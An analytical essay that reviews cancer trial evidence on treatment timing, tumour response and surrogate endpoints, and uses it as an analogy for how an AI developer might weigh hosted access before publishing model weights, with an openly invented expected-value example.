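More T cells in the blood might not mean that patients live longer. In *Dynamic Immune Responsiveness in Breast Cancer*, Udden, Obaid and colleagues (2026) consider treatment timing worth studying for this reason, but note that existing studies have not isolated its effect on patient outcomes.

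### Does the type of drug matter more than the organ?

If the order of treatment matters in lung cancer because of something about the lung, giving immunotherapy before surgery should have no special advantage in breast cancer. The best type of breast cancer for testing this is triple-negative, which lacks the two hormone receptors and the excess HER2 that other breast cancer drugs target. It accounts for 12–15% of breast cancers in the United States. Heater, Warrior and Lu (2024), in *Current and future immunotherapy for breast cancer*, report that these tumours tend to have more PD-L1 than hormone-driven breast cancers and contain more immune cells, which may make them more responsive to checkpoint inhibitors.

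In the KEYNOTE-522 trial, women with this cancer had chemotherapy before surgery, and one group also had pembrolizumab before and after the operation. Komatsu and colleagues report that pembrolizumab increased complete responses and improved event-free and overall survival. The IMpassion030 trial tested a different checkpoint inhibitor, atezolizumab, with chemotherapy after surgery. Women who received it did not stay free of invasive disease significantly longer than those who had chemotherapy alone. A third trial, A-BRAVE, tested avelumab after other treatment and also missed its main targets, although survival results tended to favour the drug.

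The pattern in lung cancer is less clear. Berjaoui and colleagues count six large trials that started immunotherapy before surgery, and event-free survival improved in all six, with hazard ratios from 0.40 to 0.68. Trials that started it after surgery had mixed results. Xu and Jiang (2026) compare four large ones in *非小细胞肺癌围术期免疫治疗的模式演变*, a Chinese review of immunotherapy around lung surgery. Patients stayed free of disease longer in IMpower010 and KEYNOTE-091, but BR.31 and ANVIL showed no significant benefit.

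Even the two successful trials are hard to reconcile. In IMpower010, most of the benefit went to patients whose tumours had high levels of PD-L1. In KEYNOTE-091, patients with high levels had no clear benefit, but those with intermediate levels did.

The type of drug therefore seems to matter more than the organ. Giving chemotherapy before rather than after surgery has made little or no measurable difference to survival in breast or lung cancer. Immunotherapy trials have succeeded more consistently in both cancers when treatment began before surgery. From these results alone, the order would look important for immunotherapy.

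 However, these trials differed in too many other ways to support a firm conclusion.

KEYNOTE-522 used pembrolizumab, which blocks PD-1 on T cells, while IMpassion030 used atezolizumab, which blocks PD-L1 on cancer cells. KEYNOTE-522 also gave pembrolizumab both before and after surgery, so the longer treatment might partly explain its success. To isolate the effect of giving treatment before surgery, the trial would have needed another group of women who had surgery first and then the same chemotherapy and pembrolizumab.

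The lung trials also differed in when they gave chemotherapy. Those that started treatment before surgery gave it together with immunotherapy. In the four that started treatment after surgery, patients who had chemotherapy generally finished it before starting immunotherapy. If the two treatments work better together, that alone could make early treatment look superior. But it can't explain the result of IMpassion030, which combined them.

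The trials also enrolled different patients. Trials of treatment after surgery enroll people whose operation has already succeeded, and count recurrences from then on. Trials that begin before surgery include people whose cancer will grow during treatment or who will turn out to be inoperable, and count both as events. The hazard ratios from the two kinds of trial therefore measure different things.

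Xu and Jiang cite a meta-analysis in which the hazard ratio for death was 0.65 when immunotherapy began before surgery and 0.91 when it began afterwards. The confidence intervals barely overlap, so the main concern is differences between the trials rather than chance, and pooling more patients does not remove those differences. Xu and Jiang prefer treatment before surgery, but they acknowledge that the case rests mostly on indirect comparisons and that no randomised trial has directly compared the two approaches in lung cancer.

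### Patients who never reach surgery

Hospital records allow a more direct comparison, but they can leave out the patients for whom early treatment went worst. Komatsu and colleagues used an American database to compare 21,340 women who had chemotherapy and immunotherapy before surgery for triple-negative breast cancer with 417 who had both after surgery. Three-year survival was 88.6% among women treated before surgery and 81.6% among those treated after. After adjustment for age, stage and other characteristics, the hazard ratio for death was 0.52.

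That analysis included only women who had surgery, so it left out those whose cancer spread during early treatment to the point that surgery no longer made sense. Komatsu and colleagues therefore added 1,306 women who had received the drugs but never had surgery, and counted them all in the early-treatment group. The hazard ratio rose to 0.66, which means the apparent reduction in the death rate fell from 48% to 34%.

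The second figure may be too harsh, since some of those women may never have planned to have surgery. It may also be too generous, because the 417 women who had treatment after surgery were seven years older on average, and their doctors had chosen an unusual sequence for reasons the database does not record. Komatsu and colleagues describe the findings as hypothesis-generating.

Randomised trials avoid the first problem by counting everyone in the group to which chance assigned them. In CheckMate 816, surgery was cancelled for 15.6% of the nivolumab group and 20.7% of the chemotherapy-alone group. According to Medicine Matters, the reason was cancer progression in 7% and 10% of patients respectively, and side effects in only 1% of each group. The rest included patients who refused surgery, had poor lung function or turned out to have tumours that surgeons could not remove.

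Nivolumab therefore did not stop people from reaching surgery, and may have helped some of them reach it. But both groups had to wait, so the trial doesn't show how many patients missed surgery because of the wait. Some patients whose cancer progressed within a few weeks would probably have relapsed soon after an immediate operation, but others may have lost a chance of cure.

The older chemotherapy trials are more informative here because their comparison groups went straight to surgery. Delaying surgery evidently harmed some patients in these trials, but it did not leave patients worse off on average. One French trial of only 26 patients stopped early because so many cancers grew during chemotherapy. But across all 15 trials in the 2014 meta-analysis, patients who had chemotherapy first were no more likely to die within six months. In the 11 trials that supplied data on the extent of surgery,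 surgeons removed the whole tumour about as often in both groups.

These averages apply to patients like those in the trials. Berjaoui and colleagues point out that investigators had already judged everyone in the six immunotherapy trials fit for surgery. For a patient with weak lungs or a tumour at the limit of what a surgeon can remove, a smaller setback could rule out surgery.

A developer judging its hosted trials should likewise count every model that entered one. If it counts only the models it later published, it will leave out those that turned out to have serious problems, and the resources spent testing them.

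### The closest test of order

SWOG S1801, a trial in melanoma, comes closest to testing the order of immunotherapy on a larger scale. It enrolled 313 patients with stage IIIB to IV disease that surgeons could still remove. Both groups were due to have surgery and 18 doses of pembrolizumab. One group had surgery before any of the doses, and the other had it after the first three. The planned treatment differed only in whether those three doses came before or after surgery.

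After two years, 72% of the patients who started treatment before surgery were free of events, against 49% of those who started it afterwards (p = 0.004). This difference is much larger than in any of the chemotherapy sequencing trials. If this result is right, the order of treatment can matter a great deal.

Olivier and Prasad (2024), in *Neoadjuvant followed by adjuvant pembrolizumab in melanoma*, object to how the trial counted events. An event could be a recurrence, a death, or a failure to reach the next stage of treatment, for instance because the cancer had grown or the patient had complications. The protocol assigned an event date of day 84 to everyone who did not register for post-surgery treatment, whatever the reason and whenever the problem arose.

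This rule could distort the results in either direction. If a patient's cancer grew on day 40, the trial recorded the event on day 84, which made the patient appear to have stayed well longer. But patients who started with pembrolizumab could take up to 23 weeks to reach the treatment after surgery, compared with 12 weeks for the surgery-first group. If a patient in the pembrolizumab group had a setback on day 150, the trial also recorded it on day 84, which made the early treatment look worse. Olivier and Prasad say the net effect is unknown because the published results do not give the real dates.

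The rule probably explains little of the 23-percentage-point gap at two years. It changed the dates of events in roughly the first five months but did not remove them from the count, and all of them would have happened by two years under either method.

The objection about missing patients is more serious. When a patient leaves a trial, researchers count the time up to that point and assume the patient then fared like those who stayed. This method, called censoring, gives misleading results if patients leave because they are doing badly. Olivier and Prasad estimated from the published survival curves that 27 patients in the early-treatment group were censored within six months, against 19 in the surgery-first group. Some may have left because of side effects, and frail patients might also have been more likely to relapse.

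Olivier and Prasad then recalculated the result as if the eight extra patients had each had an event when they left, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. That assumption is pessimistic, and eight patients are only about 5% of the early-treatment group of 154, so most of the 23-point gap would remain. But because the result's statistical significance depends on what happened to those eight patients, the trial does not settle the question.

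S1801 was also a phase 2 trial, the kind that researchers normally use to decide whether a larger trial is worthwhile. Olivier and Prasad cite olaratumab, a sarcoma drug that appeared to extend survival by 12 months in a phase 2 trial. A larger trial later found no benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

The S1801 result is for event-free survival at a median follow-up of 14.7 months. Xu and Jiang cite the trial as proof of better long-term survival, but the result does not show that. Patients whose melanoma returns can be treated again, and Mansour and Schmalbach report that combined immunotherapy has raised five-year survival in stage IV melanoma from 15% to 52%. A large difference in recurrences could therefore lead to a smaller difference in deaths.

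A later phase 3 trial, NADINA, showed an even larger effect but is a poorer test of whether treatment order matters. Its 423 patients had either two cycles of ipilimumab and nivolumab before surgery, or surgery followed by nivolumab alone. After one year, 83.7% of the first group and 57.2% of the second were free of events. But only the first group received ipilimumab, and doctors adjusted its later treatment according to how the tumour had responded, so these differences could also have contributed to the result.

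S1801 and NADINA together make it likely that starting immunotherapy before surgery helps people with melanoma. They are weaker evidence about lung cancer, because those patients usually also have chemotherapy and their tumours may provoke a different immune response.

### What do the doses after surgery add?

Even if early immunotherapy works better, researchers don't know how much of the benefit comes from each part of the treatment. Patients in CheckMate 816 had nivolumab only before surgery. The other five large lung trials were perioperative, meaning that patients had immunotherapy both before and after surgery, often continuing for about a year afterwards. Their comparison groups had no immunotherapy at either stage. Berjaoui and colleagues note that none of the trials randomised patients separately for the later phase.

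Xu and Jiang suspect that doses given after surgery add little. Five-year survival was 65.4% in CheckMate 816 and 64.6% with pembrolizumab in KEYNOTE-671, where patients could have up to 13 more doses after surgery. However, KEYNOTE-671 included patients with more advanced cancer, up to stage IIIB. If these patients would otherwise have done worse, similar survival could mean that the extra doses helped.

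Comparing each trial with its own control group partly avoids this problem. The hazard ratio for death was 0.72 in both trials, although the KEYNOTE-671 figure comes from an earlier analysis. This is consistent with the doses after surgery adding little, but both confidence intervals are wide, and KEYNOTE-671 gave four cycles before surgery instead of three.

The investigators in CheckMate 77T, another perioperative trial, tried to isolate the effect of treatment after surgery by counting events only from the date of surgery. Patients on nivolumab did better during that period. But as Gathers and colleagues explain, those patients had also received nivolumab before surgery, and the comparison group had not. T cells that multiplied during the early treatment could have protected them after surgery, even if the later doses did nothing.

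*The Role of Adjuvant Chemotherapy in Operable Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* describes a cleaner test, a French trial in which 528 patients had chemotherapy either entirely before surgery or partly before and partly after. More patients completed the treatment when all of it came first, but survival was about the same.

The answer matters to patients because longer treatment can cause more side effects. In CheckMate 77T, side effects led 19.3% of the nivolumab group to stop treatment, against 7.4% of the comparison group. To learn whether the later doses help enough to justify their side effects, researchers would have to give everyone the same immunotherapy before surgery and then randomly assign half of them to stop. Regulators have already approved several of the longer regimens, so many patients now receive immunotherapy both before and after surgery without anyone knowing whether they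 need the later doses.

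## When does seeing a tumour respond improve the treatment that follows?

Seeing how a tumour responded improves later treatment only if doctors can use what they see to change the treatment in a way that helps. For a long time, they had little to offer women who still had cancer at surgery. Giving them more chemotherapy after the operation failed to improve outcomes and only added side effects, as NEJM Journal Watch noted.

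Two randomised trials, CREATE-X and KATHERINE, changed this. They enrolled only patients with residual disease, meaning invasive cancer that remained after neoadjuvant therapy, and tested a new drug in half of them.

### Two drugs for cancer that survived treatment

In CREATE-X, investigators in Japan and South Korea assigned 910 women with HER2-negative cancer to usual care with or without capecitabine, a chemotherapy drug taken as tablets. According to *Recent advances in neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer*, the capecitabine course lasted 18 or 24 weeks, and 68% of the women had hormone-driven cancer and also took hormone-blocking drugs.

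KATHERINE enrolled 1,486 patients with HER2-positive cancer who had already received trastuzumab with chemotherapy. Half continued trastuzumab, and half switched to trastuzumab emtansine (T-DM1), which uses the same antibody to carry a chemotherapy drug to cells with excess HER2. All patients were due to receive 14 cycles. The results below come from *Adjuvant Capecitabine for Breast Cancer after Preoperative Chemotherapy* (2017) and *Survival with Trastuzumab Emtansine in Residual HER2-Positive Breast Cancer* (Geyer, Untch and colleagues, 2025).

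| | CREATE-X, at five years | KATHERINE, at seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Capecitabine added, against usual care | T-DM1, against trastuzumab |
| Alive without the cancer returning* | 74.1% against 67.6% | 80.8% against 67.1% |
| Alive | 89.2% against 83.6% | 89.1% against 84.4% |
| Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.90) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.87) |

*The two trials define this slightly differently. CREATE-X also counts second cancers as events.

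The KATHERINE result is the more secure of the two, with a median follow-up of 8.4 years. CREATE-X stopped early because an interim analysis had met its target. CancerNetwork's *Adjuvant Capecitabine Improves Survival in Residual Invasive Breast Cancer* gives the median follow-up at that point as 3.6 years. Trials that stop early because of good results tend to overstate the benefit, because they stop when chance favours the drug.

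Capecitabine and T-DM1 both have side effects. Of the women who took capecitabine, 73.4% developed hand-foot syndrome, a soreness and reddening of the palms and soles. Severe side effects occurred in 26.1% of patients on T-DM1, compared with 15.7% of those on trastuzumab.

It is less clear which women capecitabine helps. Five-year survival rose from 70.3% to 78.8% among women with triple-negative cancer, but they made up about a third of the trial, so their gain of 8.5 percentage points accounts for only about half of the overall gain of 5.6. The rest came from women with hormone-driven cancer, so *Triple-Negative Breast Cancer: A Review of Current Curative Intent Therapies* can't be quite right to attribute the benefit exclusively to women with triple-negative cancer. The gain in the hormone-driven subgroup was small, though, and could be chance.

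### What did finding out add?

Neither trial randomised patients between neoadjuvant therapy and immediate surgery. All the patients had already had neoadjuvant therapy and surgery, so the trials measured the new drug's effect in women known to have residual disease. How much it helped to know about the residual disease depends on how doctors would have treated these women without knowing.

ESMO's *Trastuzumab Emtansine Improves OS with Sustained Improvement in iDFS* reports that 45–66% of patients with HER2-positive cancer who are given drugs before surgery have residual disease. In a group of 1,000 such women, that could be 500. At KATHERINE's rates, about 78 of the 500 would die within seven years if they all received trastuzumab, and about 55 if they all received T-DM1.

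If all 1,000 had gone straight to surgery, nobody could have identified those 500. If their doctors had then given everyone trastuzumab, about 23 women would have died because that information was missing. Giving everyone T-DM1 instead might have saved the same 23 women without any test, but it would have exposed the other 500 to a harsher drug they didn't need. About 52 of them would have had severe side effects that trastuzumab would not have caused. Compared with giving everyone T-DM1, seeing how the tumour responds first saves no lives but spares those 52 women the side effects. Both figures assume that T-DM1 works as well in women who have surgery first, which KATHERINE did not test.

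The Spanish-led GEICAM/CIBOMA trial gave capecitabine regardless of how tumours had responded. *Triple-negative breast cancer: recent treatment advances* reports that the trial's 876 patients all had early triple-negative cancer and had finished standard chemotherapy before or after surgery. Five-year survival was 86.2% with capecitabine and 85.9% without it. Both reviews suggest that capecitabine looked weaker here because the trial included women whose tumours had already responded.

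That explains only some of the gap. About a third of triple-negative tumours disappear completely with chemotherapy, according to a meta-analysis that Zaborowski and Wong cite. If capecitabine did nothing for women whose tumours disappeared but helped the rest as much as it did in CREATE-X, the average gain would be nearly six percentage points. The gain in GEICAM/CIBOMA was 0.3 points. Its patients also received a lower dose and had a much better outlook to begin with, and its confidence interval for deaths (0.66 to 1.28) is wide enough to include a useful benefit. Choosing patients by response is probably right, but the comparison between these two trials is weak evidence for it.

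Residual disease also doesn't guarantee that the next drug will help. The avelumab trial A-BRAVE missed its primary endpoints, although 82% of its patients had residual disease. *Revisiting the standard of care for immune checkpoint inhibitors* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports three-year disease-free survival of 68.3% with avelumab and 63.2% without. Overall survival was 84.8% with the drug and 76.3% without, but this was a secondary endpoint, and Guo and colleagues want larger studies to confirm it.

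The value of seeing a tumour's response also changes as treatments change. *Trastuzumab emtansine versus trastuzumab plus pertuzumab for HER2-positive breast cancer* notes that guidelines now recommend two HER2 antibodies before surgery, so KATHERINE's results may not apply exactly to today's patients. A newer drug, trastuzumab deruxtecan, proved more effective than T-DM1 in DESTINY-Breast05, a trial of 1,635 patients with high-risk residual disease. After three years, 92.4% of the deruxtecan group were alive and free of invasive disease, against 83.7% of the T-DM1 group. Drug-related lung inflammation was more common with deruxtecan (9.6% against 1.6%), and two patients with this inflammation died.

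A developer that finds a weakness during hosted access, but has no better safeguard to try, is where doctors were before CREATE-X.

### Why a good sign for a patient can mislead about a drug

Complete response is one of the best predictors of survival in breast cancer. The largest analysis is CTNeoBC, which the US drug regulator, the FDA, set up to find out whether trials could measure response instead of survival. *Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer* (Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) pooled 11,955 patients from 12 trials. About 18% had no invasive cancer left in the breast or lymph nodes, and they died at roughly a third of the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.36). In triple-negative cancer the hazard ratio was 0.16.

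Under a looser definition that required only a clear breast, regardless of the lymph nodes, 22% of patients had a complete response, but the hazard ratio weakened to 0.51.

Cortazar and colleagues then looked at ten randomised comparisons between treatments to see whether the treatments that increased complete responses the most also improved survival the most. They found almost no relationship. R², which runs from 0 (one quantity doesn't help predict the other) to 1 (it predicts the other perfectly), was 0.03 for event-free survival and 0.24 for overall survival.

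Statisticians call these two questions patient-level and trial-level surrogacy. For example, pupils who do well in a practice exam usually do well in the real one, so the practice score is a good surrogate for each pupil's final result. But if a teacher drills the class on the practice questions, practice scores will rise and final results may not. To find out whether practice scores can be used to judge teaching methods, researchers would have to try many methods and check whether those that raised practice scores most also raised final results most. They could not answer this trial-level question just by showing that individual pupils' two scores are strongly linked.

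Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, give three reasons why a cancer drug's effect on tumour response may not predict its effect on survival. The drug may affect survival in ways unrelated to the tumour's response, for instance through a fatal side effect. Some patients may have milder disease, which makes them more likely both to respond and to live, as in the B-18 trial. Doctors may also change the treatment because of the response.

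The last of these is the most interesting here, because it means acting well on early information makes that information look worse. Suppose an old drug clears 200 tumours in every 1,000 and a new one clears 400. Suppose also that 10% of women with a complete response die, that 30% of the others die, and that clearing the tumour is what lowers the risk of death.

- With no further treatment, 260 women die on the old drug and 220 on the new one, a difference of 40.
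- If a rescue drug such as T-DM1 cuts deaths among women with residual disease from 30% to 20%, 180 die on the old drug and 160 on the new one, a difference of 20.

Everyone is better off, but the new drug's advantage has halved because more women on the old drug got the rescue treatment. Earl, Provenzano and colleagues (2015) expected this in *Neoadjuvant trials in early breast cancer*. They wrote that the link between response and long-term outcome would probably weaken further if treatments for non-responders succeeded.

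Raising the response rate may still improve survival despite the CTNeoBC result, because in most of its trials the two groups' complete response rates differed by only 1 to 11 percentage points. If ten extra women in every 100 respond, and each becomes 20 percentage points more likely to survive, survival for the whole group rises by two points. In a trial of 1,000 people, chance can easily hide or reverse a difference of that size. The analysis tried to allow for such errors, but with only ten comparisons the interval for overall survival ran from 0 to 0.70. Only NOAH, which added trastuzumab to chemotherapy, had a large difference in response rates. Complete responses rose from 15% to 35%, and the share of patients free of events after five years was 13 percentage points higher, although trastuzumab after surgery may have contributed. Cortazar and colleagues still think a drug that markedly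 raises complete responses is reasonably likely to help patients in the long run.

Later work has also found complete response to be a poor way to compare drugs. Oriecuia and Specchia (2021), in *Evaluation of pathological complete response as surrogate endpoint*, concluded that regulatory trials in early breast cancer should not use it as their main measure. The ASCO Post's *Pathologic Complete Response as Surrogate for Event-Free and Overall Survival* describes an analysis of HER2-positive trials in which drugs' effects on complete response were only weakly linked to their effects on survival, despite hopes that a link would appear in a single type of cancer with a well-targeted drug. Conforti and Loibl (2025), in *Surrogate End Points for Overall Survival in Neoadjuvant Randomized Clinical Trials*, analysed 15 comparisons with 12,247 patients and found an R² of 0.07 for overall survival.

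Recent immunotherapy trials show that tumour response can overstate or understate a drug's longer-term benefit. In GeparDouze, which enrolled 1,550 patients with triple-negative breast cancer, atezolizumab raised complete responses from 57.0% to 63.3%, but Guo and colleagues report that four-year survival was 90.2% with the drug and 89.5% without it. In the smaller GeparNuevo trial, Zaborowski and Wong report that durvalumab raised complete responses only modestly, yet three-year disease-free survival was 84.9% with it and 76.9% without. Someone choosing between the two drugs by tumour response could have rejected the one that helped more.

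Waiting longer gives a better surrogate. For survival free of invasive disease, Conforti and Loibl found an R² of 0.46, which rose with longer follow-up until about three years. Buyse and colleagues explain that the FDA's compromise is to accept complete response as grounds for provisional approval, but require the manufacturer to show a long-term benefit later to keep the drug on the market.

An AI developer runs into the trial-level problem if it compares two kinds of safety training by counting abuse reports during hosted access, because a training method can lower the count without making the published weights harder to misuse. If the developer fixes every problem it finds, the number of problems found will stop predicting harm, for the same reason that rescue drugs weaken the link in cancer. The missing correlation would then be a sign of success, though it would look as if the developer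 had learned nothing from the hosted period.

### How much can two weeks tell?

A full course of neoadjuvant chemotherapy takes three to six months. Waiting for a complete response to hormone-blocking drugs would take longer. In a study of 120 women that Zaborowski and Wong describe, 2.5% had a complete response after four months of letrozole, 5% after eight months and 17.5% after a year.

The British POETIC trial assigned 4,480 postmenopausal women with hormone-driven breast cancer to surgery with or without an aromatase inhibitor, a drug that stops the body making oestrogen. Women given the drug took it for two weeks before the operation and two weeks after. Two weeks is too short to shrink a tumour much, so pathologists measured Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells, in the biopsy and again in the tissue removed at surgery. If the percentage of cells with Ki-67 falls, the drug is slowing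 the cancer's growth. Most women wait about two weeks for an operation anyway, so the treatment adds almost no delay.

As a forecast it worked well. Among women with HER2-negative cancer who took the drug, the investigators reported these risks of recurrence within five years:

| Ki-67 before treatment | Ki-67 after two weeks | Recurrence within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 4.3% |
| High | Low | 8.4% |
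| High | High | 21.5% |

The second Ki-67 measurement adds little for a woman whose first is low, since she is likely to do well regardless. If her first is high, the second helps tell whether her risk is about one in 12 or about one in five.

Taking the drug around surgery did not detectably reduce recurrence. Cancer returned in about 9% of the women who took it and 10% of those who did not (hazard ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.75 to 1.12). Nearly all the women in both groups had years of hormone treatment afterwards, so four extra weeks were unlikely to make much difference. POETIC did not randomise women with high Ki-67 to different later treatments, so it can't show that measuring Ki-67 improved anyone's outcome.

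The ALTERNATE trial gives some reason to doubt that chemotherapy, the obvious next step for those women, would help. Women in the trial received hormone-blocking drugs before surgery, and doctors switched them to chemotherapy if more than 10% of the tumour's cells still had Ki-67 after four weeks. Only 4.8% of those who switched had a complete response. Zaborowski and Wong conclude that tumours resistant to hormone treatment seem to resist chemotherapy too. However, complete responses are rare in hormone-driven cancer under any treatment and are an unreliable way to compare treatments. The women who switched may have benefited in ways that ALTERNATE did not detect.

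Doctors can learn something about how a tumour is likely to respond without delaying surgery. Laboratories can measure the activity of 21 genes in the original biopsy and combine the results into a recurrence score. In a meta-analysis of 1,744 patients, 10.9% of those with high scores had a complete response to chemotherapy, compared with 1.1% of those with lower scores. A doctor who sees a low score therefore knows that months of chemotherapy before surgery are very unlikely to clear the tumour. Similarly, a developer has little reason to use six months of hosted access to answer a question that its own staff could settle in two weeks of testing.

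### When a good result means less treatment

CREATE-X and KATHERINE added treatment after a poor response. Doctors would also like to remove treatment after a good response, but this is harder to justify. Most patients who respond well do well whatever treatment follows, so a trial needs many of them to detect a small harm from treating them less.

Seeing how a tumour responds to chemotherapy may help doctors decide how much radiotherapy to give. *Tailoring radiotherapy in cT1–2N1 breast cancer to nodal response on primary chemotherapy* (2026) reports ten-year results from a Dutch study in which doctors gave less radiotherapy when chemotherapy had cleared the cancer from the lymph nodes. It concludes that this could spare patients side effects and improve their quality of life. But the study was a registry, so it had no comparison group of similar women assigned to full radiotherapy.

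OptimICE-pCR enrols patients with triple-negative breast cancer who have had a complete response to chemotherapy with pembrolizumab. Under the KEYNOTE-522 regimen, they would continue pembrolizumab for about six months after surgery. The trial, which plans to enrol about 1,300 patients, randomly assigns half to continue and half to stop, to test whether those who stop do almost as well. If they do, future patients with a complete response could avoid months of a drug that can permanently damage the thyroid and other glands.

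The trial appears to have no published results yet. It is not in Guo and colleagues' April 2026 table of large immunotherapy trials with reported outcomes in this cancer. Until results are published, a woman who skips the later doses after a complete response is relying on her good prognosis, without evidence from a randomised trial that those doses are unnecessary for her.

### When the response decides whether to operate

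In breast cancer, the best evidence of response comes too late to affect the decision to operate, because a pathologist can confirm a complete response only in tissue that a surgeon has already removed. In the British NeST study, which Zaborowski and Wong describe, 34.5% of the patients who had a mastectomy after chemotherapy had no cancer left in the breast. Even together, mammography, ultrasound, MRI and PET scans can't reliably identify these patients before surgery. In the early trials, cancer often returned in the breast when doctors skipped surgery based on an examination.

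The case for avoiding surgery is stronger in rectal cancer. Doctors can feel many of these tumours with a finger and look at the bowel lining through an endoscope as often as they need to. Patients also have more to gain, because the operation can leave them with a permanent colostomy bag or with lasting bowel, bladder and sexual problems. If the tumour seems to have gone after chemotherapy and radiotherapy, some doctors therefore offer "watch and wait", which means frequent examinations and an operation only if the cancer grows back.

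The OPRA trial tested this in 324 patients with stage II or III rectal cancer. Everyone had chemotherapy and chemoradiotherapy (radiotherapy with a low dose of chemotherapy), and the investigators randomised only the order. Doctors then examined the patients and recommended surgery for those with an incomplete response. The other 225, about three quarters of those examined, went on to watch and wait.

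The tumour grew back in 81 of the 225 patients (36%). Of these regrowths, 94% appeared within two years and 99% within three, so doctors know when to monitor patients most closely. After five years, 54% of the patients who had chemoradiotherapy first were alive with the rectum intact, compared with 39% of those who had chemotherapy first. Disease-free survival was about 70% in both groups.

Rescue surgery seemed to work. Patients who had the operation after regrowth had a five-year disease-free survival of 64%, the same as patients who had it straight after their first assessment. This is reassuring, but it does not show that waiting was harmless. The patients with regrowth had responded better to begin with, so they might have done better than the others if they had also had surgery straight away. OPRA can't show whether the delay did harm, because it did not randomly assign patients to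 immediate surgery or to waiting.

Monitoring a patient instead of operating works only while surgery is still possible. A developer can monitor an AI system in the same way by keeping it on hosted access, but after publishing the weights it has no equivalent of rescue surgery.

The most striking results come from the perhaps 5–10% of rectal cancers whose cells can no longer repair certain copying errors in their DNA, a fault called mismatch-repair deficiency. The errors produce abnormal proteins that T cells can recognise, which makes these tumours unusually sensitive to checkpoint inhibitors. Investigators at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York gave patients with such tumours six months of the checkpoint inhibitor dostarlimab, without chemotherapy or radiotherapy. In their 2025 report, all 49 patients with rectal cancer who had completed treatment had no detectable tumour, and none had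 surgery. At that point, 37 had stayed clear for at least a year.

Dostarlimab did less well against mismatch-repair-deficient tumours in other organs, where 35 of the 54 patients who completed treatment had a complete response. Neither group had a comparison arm, though one is hardly needed to show that the drug clears these rectal tumours, since 49 of 49 patients had a complete response. Follow-up is still too short to establish how many of the tumours will return after several years.

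## When is a reversible trial worth the delay?

A reversible trial is worth the delay if the harm it is expected to prevent by stopping a bad release outweighs the benefits lost when it blocks a good release by mistake, the benefits people miss while they wait, and any harm the trial itself does. If the results can't change the release decision, the trial prevents no harm and isn't worth even a short delay.

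The example below uses invented numbers because nobody has measured these quantities for an AI release. It still shows which quantities matter most and how quickly the answer changes as each one changes.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publication has an 8% chance of doing 900 units of damage and a 92% chance of bringing 100 units of benefit, with both measured in the same unit, such as money.

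Publishing now has a 92% chance of gaining 100 units and an 8% chance of losing 900, so it is worth 20 units on average. A developer with no way to learn more should therefore publish.

But this developer can offer hosted access first and publish only if it finds nothing seriously wrong. Suppose that this trial catches 75% of harmful models and wrongly fails 10% of harmless ones. Over 1,000 such decisions, the results would be:

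| | Publish all 1,000 now | Publish only those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless models published | 920 | 828 |
| Harmful models published | 80 | 20 |
| Total benefit | 92,000 | 82,800 |
| Total damage | 72,000 | 18,000 |
| Average value per decision | 20 | 64.8 |

Testing first gains 44.8 units per decision. In general, let p be the chance that release is harmful, L the loss if it is and B the benefit if it isn't. Let s be the chance that the trial catches a harmful model and f the chance that it fails a harmless one. If releasing now looks worthwhile, the trial adds:

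s × p × L − f × (1 − p) × B

The trial's value of information is the damage it prevents (54 units here) minus the benefit lost to false alarms (9.2 units). This is the expected gain from deciding after the test rather than before it. The trial is worth running if this gain is larger than the loss from delay plus any harm the trial does.

If each month of delay reduces the benefit by 3 units, a gain of 44.8 units offsets about 15 months. If hosted access already gives people 70% of the benefit they would get from the weights, each month reduces the benefit by only 0.9 units, and the same gain offsets about 50 months.

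If harmful models did a tenth of their damage during the trial, while still on the developer's servers, the trial's average benefit would fall by 7.2 units per decision, to 37.6. That would offset about 12 months at the higher rate of loss from delay.

### What if the trial misses most harmful models?

If the trial catches only 20% of harmful models, its gain falls from 44.8 units to 5.2, which less than two months of delay would cancel out at a loss of 3 units a month. If it catches only 10%, the trial provides no gain.

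If the trial fails 10% of harmful models, the formula gives −2, but the true value is zero because the developer should ignore the result. The trial also fails 10% of harmless models, so a failed model is no more likely to be harmful than it was before the trial. The chance that it is harmful is still 8%, and publishing is still worth 20 units on average.

With these stakes, publishing is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is below B / (B + L), or 10%. A trial is useful only if failing it raises the chance of harm above that level. A failure raises the chance from 8% to 39% if the trial catches 75% of harmful models, but only to 15% if it catches 20%, which is just enough to stop publication. The trial has to catch more than about 13% of harmful models to be useful.

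The hardest number to judge is s, because it refers to harm after publication. Suppose that 80% of harmful models do damage only after someone fine-tunes the safeguards away, and that hosted use reveals none of these. A trial that catches 75% of the others then catches 15% of all harmful models. Its gain is 1.6 units, enough to justify about two weeks' delay. If the developer's staff could catch half of all harmful models by trying to remove the safeguards themselves, with the same false alarm rate, their tests would be worth 26.8 units.

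### When the default is not to release

Suppose instead that the chance of harm is 20%. Publishing now would lose 100 units on average, so the developer should withhold the weights unless it learns something reassuring. A trial is useful in this case because a pass might make publication safe enough. It adds:

(1 − f) × (1 − p) × B − (1 − s) × p × L

With the original trial, harmless models that pass produce 72 units of benefit and harmful models that pass cause 45 units of damage, for a net gain of 27 units. A pass lowers the chance of harm from 20% to about 6.5%, below the 10% limit.

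The trial has to be more sensitive here than when the default was to publish. If it caught only half of harmful models, a model that passed would still have a 12% chance of being harmful. The developer would keep the weights private whether the model passed or failed, so the trial would be worth nothing. A pass should change the decision only if the trial catches more than 60% of harmful models.

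Delay matters less in this case because the developer was not going to publish yet anyway. Waiting still has a downside if the benefit shrinks over time, for instance because another company releases a substitute.

### How long should the trial last?

The 15 months in the example is the longest delay the information could justify. The best trial length is usually shorter, because most of a trial's information tends to come early. In the OPRA trial of rectal cancer, for example, nearly all regrowths appeared within the first two years.

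Suppose an AI trial also finds most problems early. The table uses the original stakes and false alarm rate, again with invented detection rates.

| Length of trial | Harmful models caught | Gain before delay costs | Net gain if delay costs 3 a month | Net gain if delay costs 0.9 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 26.8 | 17.8 | 24.1 |
| 6 months | 75% | 44.8 | 26.8 | 39.4 |
| 12 months | 80% | 48.4 | 12.4 | 37.6 |
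| 24 months | 82% | 49.8 | −22.2 | 28.2 |

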